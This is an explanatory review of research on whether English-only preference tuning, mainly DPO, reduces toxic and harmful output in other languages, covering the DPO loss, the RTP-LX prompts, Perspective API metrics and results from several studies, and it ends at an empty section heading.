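# English-only detoxification and harmlessness tuning: effects in other languages

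## What English-only safety tuning tries to change, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web and often in dozens of languages. Web text contains insults, threats and slurs, so the model learns to produce them too. Developers then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it safer. English-only tuning is this further training applied to a multilingual model using only English examples.

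Safety tuning needs labelled data, such as pairs of responses that people have compared. Collecting this data is expensive in any language, so English dominates. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and traced much of the imbalance to the methods, which researchers mostly designed for English and which depend on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that English received about ten times as much study as Chinese.

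Translation is the usual way around the shortage. To compare six languages, *MPO* (2025) randomly sampled 100 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of English preference pairs about safety, and translated them with Google Translate. This is cheap for 100 items but costs more for a full training set in dozens of languages. Machine translation can also lose what made a sentence offensive.

Developers would not need tuning data in other languages if English examples were enough. Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is a change in behaviour in a language that had no examples in the tuning data. "Zero-shot" describes only the tuning data, since a model that writes Hindi was already trained on a good deal of Hindi during pretraining. It is uncertain whether tuning on English examples also changes the model's existing behaviour in Hindi.

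### Three aims, in Hindi

Whether English-only tuning works in other languages may depend on what the tuning is for. Detoxification is training or editing that makes a model produce less toxic text, even after a toxic prompt. Given the Hindi prompt "Tum bevakoof ho, aur…" ("You are a fool, and…"), an untreated multilingual model will often continue in the same tone. For English-only detoxification to work in Hindi, it has to make abusive continuations less likely, but it doesn't have to remove what the model encodes about insults. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) builds on earlier evidence that preference tuning leaves the ability to write toxic text in place and dampens the internal activity that brings it out. Tuning in English therefore helps in Hindi if the parts of the model it dampens are also active in producing Hindi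 insults.

If a user types "Mere padosi ko dhamki bhara patra likho" ("Write a threatening letter to my neighbour"), the model should decline. Harmlessness tuning trains a model to favour safe responses to harmful requests. For English-only tuning to work here, the model's internal state for the Hindi request has to resemble its state for harmful English requests closely enough to trigger the trained response, and that response has to be a refusal in Hindi. The model should still write a friendly letter to the same neighbour if asked. Researchers measure harmlessness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. Toxic wording is a poor measure because a threatening letter can be polite.

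Finally, suppose the user asks "Australia ki rajdhani kya hai?" ("What is the capital of Australia?") and the developer wants the model to have forgotten the answer. Canberra stands in for knowledge that developers worry about, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, the forget set, while keeping the rest, the retain set. A refusal would not count as unlearning, because a model that declines to name the capital still encodes it. English training would have to remove the stored association between Australia and Canberra, including any path by which a Hindi question retrieves it, and leave the model able to say that Sydney is a large city. If the model stores the fact partly in a form that only Hindi text activates, English training could miss that part.

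*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the tuning method used by Li and colleagues, distinguishes what a model should understand from what it should produce. A coding assistant, for example, should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should not write code at the average standard of its training data. Similarly, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time. Preference tuning selects among outputs that a model can already produce. Detoxification and refusal fit that description but forgetting does not, so success in suppressing insults is weak evidence about whether a model can be made to forget a fact, such as one about Canberra.

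According to the survey by Yong and colleagues, researchers expected by early 2024 that English safety training would carry over poorly to harmful requests in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) had found some evidence of generalisation for such requests, but concluded that developers still needed to build safety mitigations directly in the other languages. Later in 2024, however, Li and colleagues tested toxic continuations and found that English preference tuning reduced toxicity across 17 languages.

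### How preference tuning works

Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training item consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. Their training set has 24,576 items, each with one non-toxic and one toxic English continuation.

Before DPO, preference tuning usually took two stages. Developers fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward, subject to a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same objective without the reward model. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice between two options, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

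$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For any reward $r$, the language model that does best under the drift penalty has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two responses:

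$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the tuning. The logarithm of their ratio, $m(y)$, measures how much training has changed the probability of one response. $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the limit on drift enters only through this comparison with the reference model. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, the minus sign and logarithm make the loss small when that number is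 close to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training pairs.

A single pair with invented numbers makes this concrete. The prompt is "You are a fool, and".

| Continuation | Reference model | Model in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: "I want an explanation" | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Dispreferred: "nobody can stand you" | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 1/8 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The reference model's four-to-one preference for the insult does not affect this result. The third column gives the probabilities after some training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.5 \times (\ln 2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{8})$, or 1.39, which gives $\sigma = 0.80$ and a loss of 0.22.

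With $\beta = 0.1$, the same probabilities give only 0.57 and a loss of 0.56. To get back to 0.80, the preferred response would have to gain on the dispreferred one by a factor of about a million instead of 16, which over 20 tokens is a factor of two per token. A small $\beta$ thus allows a model to move a long way from where it started.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighted by one minus the value of $\sigma$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so pairs that the model already orders well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It would again be 0.22 if the probability of the polite continuation halved and that of the insult fell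 to 1/32 of its old value.

When all the training pairs are English, the loss neither rewards nor penalises changes in the model's Hindi output, and the reference model limits drift only on the English responses. Any effect on Hindi has to come through weights that both languages use.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to imitate given texts. Its loss for one example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In the example above, SFT would train on "I want an explanation" and not on the insult, which would lose probability only because the probabilities of all continuations must sum to one. DPO trains against the insult directly. The data it needs is also often easier to collect because, as Rafailov and colleagues remark, people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

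Training a model to imitate non-toxic text partly reduces its toxicity. In the English-only experiments of *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on non-toxic web text. Before this training, 88% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and afterwards 59% did. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which supervised fine-tuning for detoxification transferred poorly to other languages, but it used models such as M2M100, a translation system, so its results are not cleanly comparable with those for DPO.

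### Prompts and scores

To test whether a model has become less toxic in Hindi, researchers need Hindi prompts likely to elicit toxic text and a way to score thousands of continuations. Li and colleagues used prompts from RTP-LX, which is based on an English collection by Gehman and colleagues. Gehman's team split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used each first half as a prompt.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, selected 1,000 of these. Half were explicitly toxic; the other half looked milder but had led to a toxic ending in the original sentence. Professional translators then adapted them for a total of 28 languages, with instructions to replace American references by the nearest local equivalent where they could. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington might become Toussaint Louverture.

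For every language except English, the team added 50 to 100 culture-specific prompts. These could not contain profanity, had to be hard to translate into English, and had to be able to lead to something a native speaker would find offensive. One Thai example is "What is the role of a monarch in a country?", which is innocuous in most places but delicate in Thailand. Each language has roughly 1,000 prompts in total, or slightly more. The collection goes beyond swearing, since a multilingual list of toxic words caught only 24% of the toxic prompts on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai.

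The scores come from Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text separately. It covers 17 languages, including Hindi and English, plus Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Li and colleagues chose their 17 languages because the service could score them.

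A toxicity score runs from 0 to 1. Gehman and colleagues explain that the English scoring model was calibrated so that its score can be read as the probability that a text is toxic. A sentence scored 0.9 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.6, but not necessarily nastier. The scores also don't mean quite the same thing in every language, since *Aya Model* (2024) found that harmless English prompts were scored as toxic more often once translated into German, Hindi, Korean or Portuguese.

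Much of the field has nevertheless relied on Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that studied or used it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to repeat those evaluations with the original scorer.

A model does not give the same continuation every time, so Li and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them all. They report three measures, with $s_{ij}$ as the score of continuation $j$ to prompt $i$, $N$ as the number of prompts and $k = 25$:

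- Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages over prompts: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.
- Average toxicity is the plain mean of all scores: $\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}$.

The toxicity metrics can rank the same prompts differently. Suppose one prompt produces 24 continuations that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.80, while another produces 25 that all score 0.40. The first prompt counts as toxic and the second does not, although the second has the higher average (0.40 against 0.08). Over the two prompts, expected maximum toxicity is 0.60, toxicity probability is 50%, and average toxicity is 0.24.

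Toxicity probability is the easiest of these to misread. It measures how often at least one of a prompt's continuations scores above 0.5, so a value of 50% does not mean that half of what a model writes is toxic. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of scoring above 0.5, the chance of at least one in 25 doing so would be $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or 53%. With 10 continuations per prompt, the number in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), another multilingual test, the same model would score 26%.

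## Toxic text in 17 languages after English preference tuning

Li and colleagues tuned six models on English preference pairs and then prompted each one in 17 languages. They used about 1,000 prompts per language and scored 25 continuations per prompt, or roughly 425,000 texts per model.

### One set of English pairs, six models

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built the 24,576 training pairs to study how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2. The prompts are sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation by always choosing the most probable next token. For the dispreferred one, they used PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's internal activations during generation so that a classifier is more likely to detect a chosen attribute, here toxicity. The generation method determined each continuation's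 label, so no person ranked the two texts.

Of the six models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), BLOOM (1.7 and 7.1 billion) and Aya-23 (8 billion) are multilingual by design, while Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) were trained mostly on English text. Li and colleagues describe all six as base models, meaning they have not been trained to follow instructions. However, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, class Aya-23 as instruction-tuned.

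For mGPT and the smaller BLOOM, DPO updated every weight. For the four larger models, Li and colleagues used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains small extra matrices, called adapters, on each layer. The adapters held less than 2% of the parameters. Every run used a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value that let the model change a lot in the earlier worked example. Training stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, or after five passes through the data for full tuning and 20 for adapters. Training took less than 12 hours for the two small models and about 24 hours for Aya-23 and the Llama models. The mGPT results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. Li and colleagues don't mention repeated runs for the other models.

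### How far toxicity fell

| Model | Weights trained | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | all | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.502 → 0.157 | 18.74 → 23.68 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | all | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.493 → 0.185 | 18.56 → 25.38 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | adapters | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.517 → 0.269 | 19.07 → 21.59 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | adapters | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.557 → 0.314 | 14.31 → 17.01 |
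| Llama 3 (8B) | adapters | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.613 → 0.298 | 16.27 → 19.93 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | adapters | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.559 → 0.303 | 15.84 → 18.32 |

All three toxicity measures fell in all six models. Toxicity probability dropped by 92% in mGPT, 86% in the smaller BLOOM, and 59% to 71% in the models with adapters. The two Llama models improved at least as much as Aya-23 in relative terms, so English tuning reduced toxicity in other languages even in models not designed to be multilingual.

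The 17 languages include English, the language of the training data, but this makes little difference to the averages. Even if mGPT had produced no toxic English text after tuning, its average of 3.9% would rise only to 4.1% with English excluded.

Li and colleagues give examples of mGPT's responses to a homophobic death threat in English, Spanish and Chinese. Before tuning, the model continued the Spanish threat with an insult. After tuning, it closed the quotation and continued like a news report, in which a president confirms that some young people have died. In the Chinese version before tuning, the speaker threatened to kill the victims' families. After tuning, he said he would judge them, then added that they had done nothing wrong. The new Chinese continuation is still menacing, but neither new continuation is openly abusive.

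### The risk for a single continuation

The 46.8% for mGPT is a share of prompts, but the earlier calculation for 25 continuations also works in reverse. If every continuation has the same independent chance $p$ of scoring above 0.5, then

$$1-(1-p)^{25} = 0.468, \qquad p = 1 - 0.532^{1/25} \approx 0.025$$

The same calculation turns 3.9% into 0.16%. On this assumption, about one continuation in 40 was toxic before tuning and one in 630 afterwards. For Aya-23, the rate fell from 3.3% (one in 30) to 1.05% (one in 95).

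The model draws each continuation separately, so it is reasonable to treat continuations of the same prompt as independent. The estimate also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, which is unreasonable because RTP-LX mixes explicitly toxic prompts with milder ones. If half the prompts never led to toxic text and the other half all carried the same risk, that risk would have to be 10.4% per continuation to give 46.8% overall. The average over all prompts would then be 5.2%, about twice the first estimate.

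Unequal risk always raises the average in this way, because a prompt counts only once toward toxicity probability, however many of its continuations are toxic. Therefore, 2.5% and 0.16% are the lowest average rates that fit the published figures.

The share of toxic continuations also has upper limits. Before tuning, mGPT's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.121, so at most 24% of them can have scored above 0.5, since a larger share would have made the average higher. After tuning, the toxic share can be at most 3.9%, and only if every affected prompt produced nothing but toxic text. The true reduction within these limits can't be determined from the published averages, and it could be larger or smaller than the 16-fold drop from 2.5% to 0.16%. The average score, which requires no assumption about prompts, fell by a factor of 4.3, to 0.028. Part of this remaining average comes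 from the low scores that the classifier gives to harmless text.

The sampling method also affects these numbers. Li and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8, so at each step the model chooses only from the smallest group of most probable tokens that together hold at least 80% of the probability. If tuning pushes a slur out of that group, the model can't produce it at that step, even though it still has some probability. Measured toxicity can therefore fall further than the underlying probabilities do. Looser sampling might bring some toxic text back, but Li and colleagues report results only for this setting.

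### Languages that gained least

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Arabic also had one of the smallest falls when Li and colleagues measured the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity. The largest falls were in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French.

The four languages with the smallest gains are also the four with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li and colleagues suggest that mGPT's representations of these languages are therefore less similar to its representations of English. They found that toxicity fell further in languages whose sentences the model could match more accurately to English ones. Distance from English alone does not easily explain the pattern, since Czech uses the Latin alphabet and both Czech and Hindi are Indo-European languages, like English.

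Perspective API supports only languages with a fair amount of text online, so the experiment could not include any low-resource language. If the gains depend on how much of a language is in the model's training data, toxicity in low-resource languages would probably drop less than the 17-language average.

### Fluency, variety and benchmark scores

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Here, a second model, mT5-XL, was used to compute the perplexity of each continuation given its prompt. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Li and colleagues used medians because a few garbled continuations had extreme values. Median perplexity rose after tuning in all six models, by between 13% (the larger BLOOM) and 37% (the smaller BLOOM). For mGPT, the distributions before and after tuning overlap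 heavily, mostly between 10 and 30.

The prompts may account for part of the increase in perplexity. More abuse is often the most natural continuation of an abusive opening, so mT5-XL assigns higher perplexity even to a well-written change of tone. Perplexity after harmless prompts would be a better test of whether the tuned model had become worse at writing.

Li and colleagues also trained mGPT at five learning rates, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Higher rates reduced toxicity more but also raised perplexity, a sign of less fluent text. The main mGPT experiment used $10^{-5}$, so the 3.9% comes from the setting that produced the least toxic and least fluent text.

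Tuning made the output of four models less varied. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.781 to 0.660 in Aya-23 and from 0.803 to 0.743 in Llama 3. The drop was smaller in Llama 2 and smaller still in mGPT. Li and colleagues say the loss was greatest in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compare it to earlier findings that training on human feedback pushes English summaries towards a single style. But variety rose slightly in both BLOOM models, including the one with 7.1 billion parameters, so neither size nor the use of adapters can explain the loss by itself.

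Li and colleagues checked whether detoxification had damaged other abilities by giving the larger BLOOM model three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and MMLU uses questions from exams in many subjects. Ten of the 12 scores rose after tuning, and none changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. The two that fell were HellaSwag in Vietnamese (by 0.07 points) and MMLU in Hindi (by 0.05).

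These results are reassuring but weak evidence. BLOOM-7.1B scored between 27% and 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little ability to lose. Its HellaSwag scores are more informative, reaching 51%. The model also had the smallest proportional rise in perplexity, and its output lost no variety. Aya-23, whose output narrowed most, would have been a harder test, but Li and colleagues had only enough computing power to check one model.

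### Whether adapters explain the weaker effect in large models

The four larger models, which were trained with adapters, kept more of their toxicity than the two small ones. Li and colleagues think the difference very likely arose because adapters leave so few parameters to train. In an appendix, they test this by training BLOOM-1.7B with and without adapters, using the same data, settings and number of steps. The version with adapters remained more toxic, so adapters did weaken detoxification under these conditions.

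Adapters may not account for the whole gap. Full tuning brought BLOOM-1.7B down to 6.3% and adapters brought BLOOM-7.1B down to 14.5%, but the two runs differ in model size as well as method. Li and colleagues did not fully tune BLOOM-7.1B, which would have separated the two effects. The four models with adapters ended up between 14.5% and 23.2%, although the adapters held a similarly small share of the parameters in each. Some of that spread must come from the models themselves, for example how toxic they were at the start.

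The small BLOOM comparison may exaggerate the disadvantage of adapters. Both versions were trained for at most five passes through the data, whereas the larger models could have up to 20. Both also used the same learning rate, although developers often choose a higher one for adapters than for full tuning. Since higher learning rates made mGPT less toxic, the adapters may have changed their model too little. Li and colleagues' explanation therefore plausibly accounts for part of the gap, but their experiment cannot show whether larger models are also harder to detoxify using English data.

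### What toxicity-only pairs rule out

Earlier work had found less multilingual toxicity in preference-tuned versions of Llama 2, but those models had learned from large mixed collections of preferences, such as Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Less toxic Hindi from such a model could result from learning to refuse requests, learning to follow instructions better, or seeing non-English examples in the data. The pairs that Li and colleagues used rule out all three explanations because they contain no requests to refuse, no instructions to follow and no examples in other languages.

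The two continuations in each pair differ in how GPT-2 generated them as well as in toxicity. The dispreferred text was steered by PPLM, which can make writing clumsy, while the preferred text is GPT-2's most predictable continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia. A model could therefore reduce its loss partly by favouring plain, factual prose, and mGPT's shift towards news reports is consistent with this. Li and colleagues did not run a control using pairs in which PPLM steers the dispreferred text towards a harmless topic. If training on those pairs still reduced toxicity, style would be part of the cause.

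Neplenbroek and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the preferred texts alone increased toxicity, so imitating those texts does not seem to be enough to reduce it. DPO's advantage probably depends on the contrast with the toxic continuation, though their result does not show which difference between the two texts matters.

Jigsaw's involvement in both training and testing may also make the results look better than they are. The classifier that Lee and colleagues used to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text was trained on a Jigsaw dataset of labelled comments, and Perspective API, which scored the outputs, is a Jigsaw product. The tuning therefore discouraged roughly the kind of text that Perspective API was built to detect.

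### Later tests and other preference methods

Neplenbroek and colleagues also ran DPO with the same pairs on four instruction-tuned models, three of them newer than the models above. Toxicity in other languages fell in all four.

Supervised fine-tuning on English has been less successful. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, trained four multilingual models on 300 non-toxic sentences from one language at a time. English training raised the average toxicity of Aya Expanse, a successor to Aya-23, from 23 to 25 on a 100-point scale, while Spanish training lowered it to about 13. These results are hard to compare with those from DPO, because 300 sentences are far fewer than 24,576 pairs and Beniwal and colleagues did not test DPO.

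The closest test from 2026, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), used DPO for a different purpose, to train models to refuse harmful requests. It started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests, and trained them on pairs in which the preferred answer to a harmful request was a refusal. One training set had 2,889 pairs, all in English. With every training set, the share of harmful responses on RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts fell from about 20% in each language to below 5%.

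This suggests that training on English preference pairs about refusal can also reduce harmful responses to toxic prompts in other languages. The training rewarded refusals, and the judges were models that classify responses as safe or unsafe rather than Perspective API, so this does not replicate Li and colleagues' result.

All of these preference-tuning experiments used DPO. Li and colleagues left PPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO for future work. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites only two studies, by Li and colleagues and by Neplenbroek and colleagues, to support its statement that preference tuning can transfer across languages. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of English-only detoxification that uses another preference method or a model released in 2025 or 2026.

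The choice of tuning method could change the result. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, trains on text the model has just written, so its training data reflects the model's current mistakes. Li and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of texts that GPT-2 wrote. KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad rather than from pairs. ORPO has no reference model, so it lacks DPO's limit on how far the model can drift. Without that limit, English tuning might be more effective in Hindi, or it might damage the model's Hindi more.

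Transfer may not depend on DPO. Li and colleagues cite a summarisation study in which reinforcement learning with an English reward model carried over to other languages. They also cite work on question answering in which preference tuning on mostly English data made models worse in other languages, so success on one task does not reliably predict success on another.

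## Side effects in other languages and limits of the toxicity scores

A toxicity score can fall for reasons that don't help the user. A model tuned on English may stop insulting people in Hindi, but it may also switch to English, write worse Hindi or use insults that the classifier misses. To find out how much this happens, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured both how toxic models were after English tuning and how well they still wrote in other languages.

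### Choosing models that stay in the user's language

The researchers started with seven instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and first measured language consistency, the share of responses written entirely in the language of the prompt. Each model continued up to 1,000 harmless sentences per language, such as "The door was already open", and an automatic detector identified the language of the continuations. Across 19 languages other than English, Llama 3 stayed in the prompt's language only 15% of the time, Mistral 0.3 31% and the smaller Gemma 2 model 54%.

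Neplenbroek and colleagues dropped those three and tuned the other four, which had responded in the prompt's language 72% (Aya 23), 75% (Aya Expanse), 81% (Llama 3.1) and 83% (Gemma 2 9B) of the time before any detoxification. The results may not hold for models that stray from the prompt's language more often.

### English DPO against English imitation

Each of the four models went through three kinds of English tuning. The first was DPO with the pairs Li and colleagues used. The second was SFT on about 95,000 comments from news websites, chosen because fewer than 10% of annotators had called them toxic. The third was SFT on only the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs, to separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

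The table gives expected maximum toxicity, averaged over the 16 languages other than English that Perspective API could score.

| Model | Before tuning | DPO | SFT on comments | SFT on preferred texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.284 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.539 | 0.341 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.442 | 0.559 | 0.571 |

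DPO reduced toxicity by 37% to 41% in three models but by only about 10% in Gemma 2 9B. Both kinds of SFT increased toxicity in every model. The DPO result for Aya 23 is close to Li and colleagues' result for the same model, a drop from 0.559 to 0.303, although Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on each pair only once.

The news comments had no prompts, and the preferred continuations follow sentences from Wikipedia, so neither SFT dataset contains examples of what to write after an insult. The SFT loss also doesn't penalize responding to an insult with more abuse. The DPO prompts are also harmless, but DPO trains the model against toxic continuations as well. If the same internal features help produce abuse after any prompt, weakening them after a Wikipedia sentence also weakens them after an insult.

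This explains why SFT might not help, but not why it made the models more toxic. SFT may have undone some of their earlier training, which for Aya Expanse, for example, included multilingual safety tuning. Unlike DPO, SFT has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and its learning rate was 30 times as high. Dan and colleagues describe a study in which teaching a model a new low-resource language weakened its refusals, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

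Forgetting can't be the whole problem, because SFT on the preferred texts also failed to reduce toxicity effectively in base models, which have no instruction tuning to forget. Gehman and colleagues did make GPT-2 less toxic by training it on non-toxic web text, but that text came from the same kind of source as their prompts. Running SFT with DPO's learning rate and a similar penalty for drift would help separate these explanations.

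### What DPO cost each model

Like Li and colleagues, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured fluency with mT5-XL, but they prompted the model with harmless sentences instead of toxic ones, so a change of tone after an insult can't inflate the perplexity. They compared fluency before and after tuning only for prompts where the model stayed in the prompt's language both times.

After DPO, Llama 3.1 answered less often in the language of the prompt. In one example, its continuation of a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was in another language. The two Aya models kept to the prompt's language about as well as before, but their text became less fluent. Toxicity fell most in these three models. Gemma 2 9B had no comparable loss, but its toxicity hardly fell. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, tuning reduced toxicity, but the model kept to the prompt's language much less often.

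Four models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a single training run also provides evidence of one. Neplenbroek and colleagues saved ten versions of Llama 3.1 during DPO. As toxicity fell, perplexity gradually rose and the model became very slightly worse at answering exam questions. Stopping earlier would have preserved more fluency but left more toxicity, much as a lower learning rate did for mGPT.

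Some side effects matter more to users than others. Someone who reads only Hindi cannot use an English reply, even a non-toxic one, but may still be able to use slightly less fluent Hindi. A rise in perplexity also does not always mean worse writing. Text that repeats the prompt is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. If tuning makes a model repeat the prompt less, perplexity rises even when the text improves.

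The diversity scores suggest that something like this happened. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that DPO increased diversity in languages other than English, whereas Li and colleagues had found that it fell in most of their models, including Aya-23. The two teams measured diversity differently, as Li and colleagues counted distinct two-token sequences and Neplenbroek and colleagues counted distinct words that had not appeared in the prompt.

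Suppose a model continues "The door was already open" by writing the same sentence again. The continuation would get the maximum score on a measure like Li's, because no two-word sequence repeats within it, but zero on the other measure, because it adds no words that weren't in the prompt. Aya 23 started with a diversity of only 22% on this second measure, so it could gain a lot by repeating the prompt less. The higher score doesn't prove that the writing is better, because irrelevant or garbled words also count as new.

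### Scoring only text in the prompt's language

If a model answers a Hindi insult in polite English, its toxicity score falls even though its Hindi may be as abusive as before. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore scored only continuations in the prompt's language. They used Perspective API to identify the language.

This check could make a model that often switches to English look less toxic, because discarding continuations makes it less likely that a very toxic one remains to count as the worst. With a 3% risk per continuation, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one scores above 0.5 falls from 53% with 25 continuations to 37% with 15.

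Toxicity in Llama 3.1 fell from 0.551 to 0.367 when Neplenbroek and colleagues counted every continuation, whatever its language, and from 0.539 to 0.341 when they applied the language filter. The two reductions are similar (33% and 37%), so neither language switching nor the smaller number of continuations can explain most of the effect. In the Aya models, language consistency did not fall, which makes language switching an even less likely explanation.

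The filtered results don't show how toxic the discarded continuations would have been in the user's language. Llama 3.1 may have switched to English on the prompts that would otherwise have led to the worst abuse.

### Imitation with 300 sentences

Beniwal and colleagues took their 300 non-toxic sentences for SFT from a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewrites of the same meaning. They trained each model on one language, then asked it to complete toxic and neutral sentences in several languages. The table shows average Perspective API scores, on a 100-point scale, before and after training on English.

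| Model | After toxic sentences | After neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 23.1 → 25.0 | 10.5 → 21.0 |
| Aya 23 | 23.0 → 23.8 | 12.4 → 19.0 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 19.9 → 19.8 | 10.4 → 17.1 |
| mT5-large | 24.5 → 9.8 | 9.9 → 7.1 |

English training did not reduce toxicity after toxic sentences in the first three models. The small rise in Aya Expanse came almost entirely from Russian, where the score rose from 22 to 35. Beniwal and colleagues write that English training led to an average reduction of 2.34 points, but in their table that figure is for Arabic training.

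The increases after neutral sentences are larger, and more worrying because most people don't start a conversation with an insult. Beniwal and colleagues suggest the models may have learned a mapping between toxic and neutral sentences. Another possibility is that the models learned to complain more, because a neutral rewrite of a hostile sentence is still hostile in meaning.

Toxicity fell sharply in mT5-large, by 14 to 15 points whichever language the model was trained on. Perplexity also rose in six of the seven languages after English training, and in Russian it rose from 20 to 76. Together, these changes look more like a general disruption of the model's output than learned avoidance of toxicity.

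Spanish training roughly halved toxicity in both Aya models, but it also raised average perplexity from 36 to 121 in Aya Expanse and from 28 to 55 in Aya 23. Increases this large suggest that the training damaged the models' language ability. Beniwal and colleagues computed perplexity with the tuned models themselves, so these numbers are not comparable with the mT5-XL scores.

The averages are also flawed because they include Amharic, which is not one of the 17 languages that Perspective API supports, and leave out Chinese, which is supported and was one of the training languages.

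Beniwal et al. and Neplenbroek et al. used different data, prompts and metrics, but both found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on non-toxic English does not detoxify the Aya models. Neither team shows that SFT must fail. Training on thousands of non-toxic replies to insults would be a fairer test, because the data would then include examples of how to respond to abuse.

### Abuse that the scores miss

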